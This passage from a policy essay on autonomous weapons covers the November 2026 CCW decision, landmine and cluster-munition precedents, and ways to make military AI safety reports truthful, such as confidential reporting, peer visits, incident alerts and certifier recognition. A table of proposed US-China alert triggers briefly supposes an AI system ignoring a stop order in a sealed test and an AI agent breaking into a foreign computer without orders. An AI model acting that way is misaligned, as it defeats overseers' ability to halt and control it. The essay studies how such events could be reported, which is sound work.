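The campaigners don't reject standards either. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement on the part of the draft that covers testing, Stop Killer Robots asked governments to make those measures legal obligations. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged the September text incomplete but good enough to start negotiating a treaty. Both organizations now want bans and standards together, and they object to governments that would accept standards alone.

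### The decision of November 21

The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the text. Support for a treaty looked strong. A UN General Assembly committee had voted on October 29 to call for negotiations, with 163 countries in favor and only five against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Nine countries abstained, including China.

Governments arrived with very different plans. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the discussion, proposed concluding talks on an AI weapons treaty by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to move faster.

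| Plan | What would the experts write? | By when? | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21. Its final document instructs the experts to draft an instrument by consensus, but it avoids the word "negotiate". They will first meet from March 1 to 5, 2027. Their 2028 report is to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Because the experts work by consensus, the United States and Russia can each block that recommendation. The members could not agree on the conference's agenda and rules of procedure.

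The new mandate is still a step forward because it is to write the instrument, while the previous one was to write only elements of one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it significant, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), while the ICRC regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The mandate specifies no outcome, and Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that such a mandate would be "a meaningless waste of resources".

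### Did technical rules delay the ban on landmines?

The same convention once tried to make landmines safer. Its 1980 protocol restricted how armies could use mines, and in May 1996 its members added technical standards. Anti-personnel mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. If an army scattered them from aircraft or artillery, at least 90% had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days. States could delay meeting some of these requirements for up to nine years.

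Governments that thought the technical rules far too weak kept pursuing a ban on mines, though the rules should have reduced the pressure for one if such rules make a weapon respectable. As the conference ended, Canada offered to host a meeting of countries that wanted a ban, and 122 countries signed one in December 1997, only 19 months later. Because they negotiated outside the convention and its consensus rule, the countries that wanted to keep their mines couldn't stop them.

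The earlier period is less clear. In the sixteen years between the first protocol and the second, armies and rebels mined much of Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. The first protocol may have let governments feel that they had dealt with the problem. But the international campaign for a ban began only in 1992, so before then there was little pressure that the protocol could have reduced.

Technical rules did help justify mines in countries that kept them. The United States never joined the ban, and when it decided in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, officials stressed that the mines would become harmless after a set time. Opponents of autonomous weapons expect a safety certificate to be used in much the same way. However, the 1996 standards bind the United States, Russia and China, none of which accepted the ban, and members must report every year on how they meet them.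 Bans can also lose members. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, show that a safety claim can also work against a weapon. Israel's M85 bomblet was supposed to destroy itself if it failed to explode on impact, and tests suggested that only 1% or 2% would remain dangerous. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, Norwegian People's Aid and other investigators counted unexploded bomblets on the ground and put the figure at about 10%. Britain, which had defended its own M85s as acceptable, gave them up and joined the 2008 ban. Critics had a specific claim to disprove, but they could do so only because the duds remained in fields where investigators could count them. Targeting errors by autonomous weapons would be harder to count, because a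 drone that mistakes a bus for a truck leaves much the same wreck as if a person had chosen the target.

These cases suggest that standards help a ban when the standards visibly fail and the ban's supporters have another forum, and that standards help governments defend a weapon they already intend to keep. The cases don't support a general rule that standards delay bans. Standards for autonomous weapons seem more likely to help governments defend the weapons in the United States and Russia, and to help a ban among the countries that voted for negotiations in October.

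### Evidence that would settle it

The legitimation claim is partly about public opinion, which researchers could test directly. They could describe the same weapon to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group that it had passed independent safety tests, and ask both whether governments should ban it. Much lower support for a ban in the group told about the tests would be good evidence for the campaigners. Legislators and military officers would be better subjects than the general public, since they make the decisions. Existing polls are less useful. Løvold cites one in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, but people who want either standards or a ban could have said yes.

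In the talks themselves, writing standards has not yet weakened the demand for a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count during the November conference, but JURIST notes that it includes countries merely open to negotiating binding rules. The approaching deadline and years of campaigning may explain the increase, however. A better test will come if the experts produce a non-binding text in 2028. The campaigners will have been right if governments that now want a treaty say that the text is enough. But if those governments take it to another forum and add the missing bans, standards will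 have prepared the way for a treaty, as they did for landmines.

Military records would show whether certificates change what armies do, but those records may stay secret for decades. The clearest evidence would be a case where commanders had held back a weapon for moral reasons and then fielded it because it passed its tests.

The dispute between Arkin and Sharkey requires different evidence, namely a comparison of autonomous and human-directed attacks on similar targets in which someone other than the attacker counts the dead. If the autonomous attacks killed far fewer civilians, a total ban would be much harder to defend on practical grounds. Someone who believes that a machine must never be allowed to decide to kill would still support a ban, and no test result could refute that belief.

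## What arrangements make safety reports more truthful?

Armies already field autonomous weapons, so reports on their safety matter whether or not the campaign to ban them succeeds. Such a report may be false because an operator fears punishment, no outsider saw the accident, the national certifier is weak, or the truth would help an enemy. Airlines, nuclear plants and navies have faced similar problems and partly solved them.

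### Protecting people who admit mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood its instructions and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then promised leniency to pilots who reported their own mistakes. But pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains the system. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and may telephone the author with questions. The staff then return the part of the form that carries the author's name, remove other identifying details and destroy the original.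 The FAA may still find that the author broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by the author in the past five years;
- the author sent the report within ten days.

By December 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan have set up similar programs.

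These figures show that people will admit mistakes in large numbers when doing so protects them. They don't include a count of unreported mistakes, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. NASA can't order anyone to fix a fault, but it has sent 7,436 alerts to people who can. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport answered an alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather.

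Armed forces could also use confidential reporting for AI, and some already have part of such a system. After a serious crash, the US Air Force runs a safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak confidentially, and a separate investigation whose findings it can publish. A drone operator could use a confidential channel to report that a drone had turned toward a bus before the operator called it off. The report should go to an office other than the Inspectorate, because the Inspectorate can ground the fleet. Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, since removing names from a report would not hide who was involved if only three people flew drones that night.

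Confidential reporting mainly helps the Inspectorate learn what is going wrong. The government still decides what to tell its neighbor, but if it has read reports of 40 near misses and certifies that there were none, it is knowingly making a false statement.

### Visits by fellow operators

Nuclear plant operators go further and let their peers watch them work. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. A team of engineers from other members spends two or three weeks at a plant, observing crews, interviewing staff and comparing what it sees with good practice elsewhere. The association keeps the team's report confidential. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, by contrast, officials question each other's written reports in Vienna without visiting the plants.

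Nuclear operators have a strong reason to learn the truth about each other's plants, because an accident at one company's plant can close another's. Germany shut eight reactors after the accident at Fukushima, thousands of miles away. The visitors can also help fix the problems they find, as the American and Russian weapons scientists could.

Secrecy makes the association's record hard to judge, and Fukushima counts against it. Tokyo Electric Power was a member, but the association's reviews at the time concentrated on how people ran a plant rather than whether its design could survive a tsunami. The association later widened its reviews to cover design and emergency planning, and made them more frequent.

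Rival armies are unlikely to copy this, since two weeks in a drone control post would teach an enemy engineer a lot about how to defeat the drones. It is more practical within one country, where navy drone crews could review the army's batteries and the Inspectorate could certify that every battery had received such a visit. Close allies could also exchange teams.

### Accidents that outsiders can notice

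A government is more likely to admit an accident if it expects others to find out anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting an accident causes it 10 units of embarrassment and getting caught hiding one causes 40. The government is then better off admitting the accident if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. That chance might be 90% for a drone that crashes across the border and 2% for one that crashes on a remote test range. A duty to report is therefore more likely to work for border crossings than for test failures.

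The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) uses a trigger of this sort. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl accident, which Moscow had not disclosed before alarms at a Swedish plant revealed it. A member must notify other states "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. It must then send what it knows about the time, place, cause and likely spread. Every member keeps a contact point available at all hours, and a state can supply details in confidence.

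The treaty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes reactors in submarines, but its list of facilities omits nuclear weapons. For accidents outside the list, members "may notify" others. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all said they would voluntarily report weapons accidents. But in a note of November 24, 1986, China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) limited China's promise to accidents that "might produce transboundary radiological effects", which would exclude an accident contained within a Chinese base.

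On October 3, 1986, a week after the Soviet Union signed the convention, an explosion and fire crippled one of its nuclear missile submarines near Bermuda. By the next day, Moscow had told Washington and announced the fire publicly, much faster than it had acted after Chernobyl. The convention was not yet in force, so a legal duty doesn't explain the faster disclosure. Moscow also had little hope of hiding a burning submarine so close to the United States.

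Detection doesn't always lead to an admission. In the autumn of 2017, instruments across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and wind patterns suggested it came from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so it was also doubtful that the convention applied. Russia evidently lost much less by being caught than the 40 in the example. For a trigger to work, outsiders must be able to show whose accident it was, and the country responsible must lose something by staying silent.

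### Collisions at sea

American and Soviet warships shadowed each other in the 1960s and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which did not limit the size of either fleet. Ships had to keep clear of each other, not simulate attacks, and announce their maneuvers with agreed signals. The two navies also had to exchange information about collisions, and their officers met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

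Reports under the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement were hard to fake because both crews had been present, often with cameras. If an American officer gave a false account of a collision, it would go to the Soviet navy, whose own crew had been involved.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them. Soviet ships still pushed against American ones in the 1980s. No such agreement can stop a state that intends to cause an incident, and CNAS doubts that one would have prevented a Russian aircraft from colliding with an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023.

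CNAS wants similar rules for drones and uncrewed ships, including a way to show that a vehicle is out of control. A ship that can't maneuver already shows two red lights, one above the other, and in American airspace a drone that has lost its link can broadcast a special transponder code. An automatic signal helps because it goes out before any official can decide to hide the problem. But in a war the enemy would see from the signal that its jamming had worked, so armed forces would turn it off.

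### A trigger for the US-China channel

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents has no public reporting threshold, which leaves each government to decide which incidents are serious. The two governments could instead list the events they would report, choosing ones that the other side has some chance of seeing.

| Event that would require an alert | Who else might notice? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
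| An uncrewed aircraft or ship crosses an agreed line without orders | The other side's radar operators | A government may call a deliberate crossing a malfunction |
| An AI agent breaks into a computer in the other country without orders | The computer's owner | The owner may not know whose agent it was |
| A weapon fires on the other side's ship without orders | The ship's crew | The alert may come too late to prevent retaliation |
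| An AI system ignores a stop order in a sealed test | Nobody | The rule depends entirely on honesty |

Cyber incidents would be the hardest to report. If an agent strayed from a spying mission, an alert would reveal the mission, so few governments would send one. Physical incidents are a better place to start. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The officers who handle those calls would be well placed to receive an alert about a stray drone.

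The recipient also has to believe the alert. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) suggest that disclosing faults in advance would help. If the invented state has already told its neighbor that its drones drift off course in heavy rain, the neighbor will more readily believe that a drone that crossed the border in a storm was lost. This gives a government a selfish reason to be candid, which it lacks for most safety reports.

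It also gives a dishonest government a way to prepare an excuse. The government could disclose the rain fault in March and send a drone across on purpose in April. But the excuse would work only for a small attack in bad weather, and it would be much less convincing the second time.

### Judging the certifier instead of the weapon

European armed forces have a method for dealing with certifiers of uneven quality. Each country has a military airworthiness authority, which decides whether its military aircraft are safe to fly. An authority that doubts another's work has to repeat it before accepting an aircraft or repair that the other approved. The Military Airworthiness Authorities Forum's *EMAD R* (2025) describes how to avoid this repetition through recognition, in which one authority examines another as an organization.

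The authority under examination first answers a long set of questions about its legal powers and how it works, with evidence for each answer. Depending on what the two countries need, the questions also cover inspections, manufacturers and aircraft certification. The examiners study the answers, visit the authority's offices to check them, and list the safety goals it doesn't meet. They may tolerate a gap or ask the authority to fix it. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate of recognition, which they can later revoke and should preferably review every four years. Each country remains responsible for its own aircraft.

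In 2015 Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain set out to recognize one another at the same time. The method has also spread beyond Europe. The United Arab Emirates Military Airworthiness Authority's *UAEMAD R* (2023) began as an adaptation of the European document.

Recognition suits allies because both sides benefit from honest answers. They can share spare parts, accept each other's repairs and fly in each other's aircraft, so a false answer could kill a friendly crew. The country that gave it could also lose its recognition, and its industry could lose some maintenance contracts as a result.

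Most of this disappears between rivals. The neighbor will never fly in the invented state's aircraft or buy its drones, so it has no use for the state's approvals, and the state loses little if the neighbor withdraws recognition. The state would also suspect the visitors of spying, though they would visit an office rather than a drone base. The visitors could ask how many inspectors work there, who can overrule those inspectors, and when the inspectors last refused to approve a drone.

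One rule from the European process would be especially useful to rivals. It requires a recognized authority to tell its partner about significant changes, such as a large cut in staff or a change in its independence from the defense ministry. Under such a rule, the Pentagon's test office would have had to report Hegseth's decision to halve it. A rival could check that notice against congressional reports and the American press. The rule would give Washington less assurance, because a notice from Beijing would be much harder to check.

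### Saying less to protect secrets

The Inspectorate could protect secrets by reporting only on its staff and procedures, as the European process mainly does. But that process deliberately doesn't judge whether an authority's technical standards are good enough, because that would take months instead of the agreed three or four days. A report like this could correctly state that the Inspectorate followed every procedure, even if it tested the drones against jammers that no modern army uses.

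Shoker and colleagues instead want states to share test results, which they argue can show what an AI model does without revealing how its developers built it. Both approaches can be right, because what needs to stay secret depends on the system. The training method may be the valuable secret for a general-purpose language model, but an enemy facing a drone may care much more about which decoy fools it than about how it was built. A state could therefore publish test results for a model that sorts supply requests and only test procedures for its weapons.

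Some figures fall between the two. The Inspectorate might report that it examined 12 drone types last year and rejected three. That wouldn't help an enemy beat the other nine, and it would be some evidence that the Inspectorate doesn't approve everything it examines. But a ministry could easily manipulate the figure by submitting a few hopeless designs to be rejected.

The state could also commit itself to its test records without showing them by publishing a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the full records, on the day it signed the certificate. If a drone later hit a bus across the border, the state could show its neighbor the relevant records, and the neighbor could check that they matched the fingerprint. Researchers at Princeton proposed a similar scheme for nuclear declarations in 2019. The fingerprint would stop the state from rewriting its records after an accident,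 but not from falsifying them at the start or refusing to open them.

### Should a safety agreement include limits?

Suppose the invented state and its neighbor are considering two draft agreements. The first covers only safety, with annual reports on each country's certifier and alerts about stray drones. The second also bans armed drones within 20 kilometers of the border and bans peacetime flights without a position signal.

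The added limits are ones that outsiders can check. CNAS considers a drone's position, markings and broadcasts verifiable, but not whether a person or software is controlling it, nor how many drones a state has sent to an area. By that standard, the two promises in the sample restraint certificate, a ceiling of 400 drones and a human decision on every target, would both be poor choices. (CNAS doesn't always follow its own advice. It recommends a pledge to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles, which it also lists as hard to verify.)

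The best argument for joining safety and limits is that a limit can remove the reason to lie about safety. In the worked example of the two drone forces, a state gained 3 from testing for its own sake, so it was tempted to skip the tests for an edge of 6 and certify that it had done them. If keeping drones away from the border cut both that edge and the careful state's loss to 2, both states would test without being watched. The neighbor could then believe the safety certificate because it could see that the border zone was empty.

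*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (Imbrie and Kania, 2019) warns that cooperation on safety may give a rival a military advantage. Limits can also help offset that advantage. For example, if cooperation improves a rival's drones, a border zone kept free of drones gives the neighboring country some protection from them.

The first argument for keeping incident alerts separate from chip export controls is speed. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left export controls out when he proposed the alerts in September. The two governments announced the channel within a week. They might still be arguing if it had depended on a deal over chips, although a proposal that required so little of either side was likely to be agreed quickly anyway.

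A border zone also discourages candor, because a government that reports a stray drone is reporting its own violation. Negotiators could borrow the FAA's solution and agree that an accidental crossing doesn't count as a violation if the owner reports it within an hour and calls the drone back. They would have to limit how often a state could use this protection, as the FAA does, or it would let states probe their neighbors' defenses.

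Finally, a dispute over limits can undermine the other commitments attached to them. CNAS warns that breaking one part of an agreement can weaken respect for the rest, citing India and China. Their agreements restricting weapons on the border may have saved lives in 2020, when soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, but both sides now regularly violate them. By contrast, Russia suspended the New START limits in 2023 but kept sending the United States the notices of missile launches required by a separate 1988 agreement. Shoker and colleagues describe those notices as a source of reassurance during the war in Ukraine.

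This last argument is about how to write the agreements, not whether to have limits. Two agreements can be negotiated as a package, and each can still stay in force without the other. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated such a package in Moscow in May 1972, signing the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before their first limits on nuclear missiles and missile defenses. The incidents agreement remained in force after the limit on missiles expired in 1977 and the United States left the treaty on defenses in 2002.
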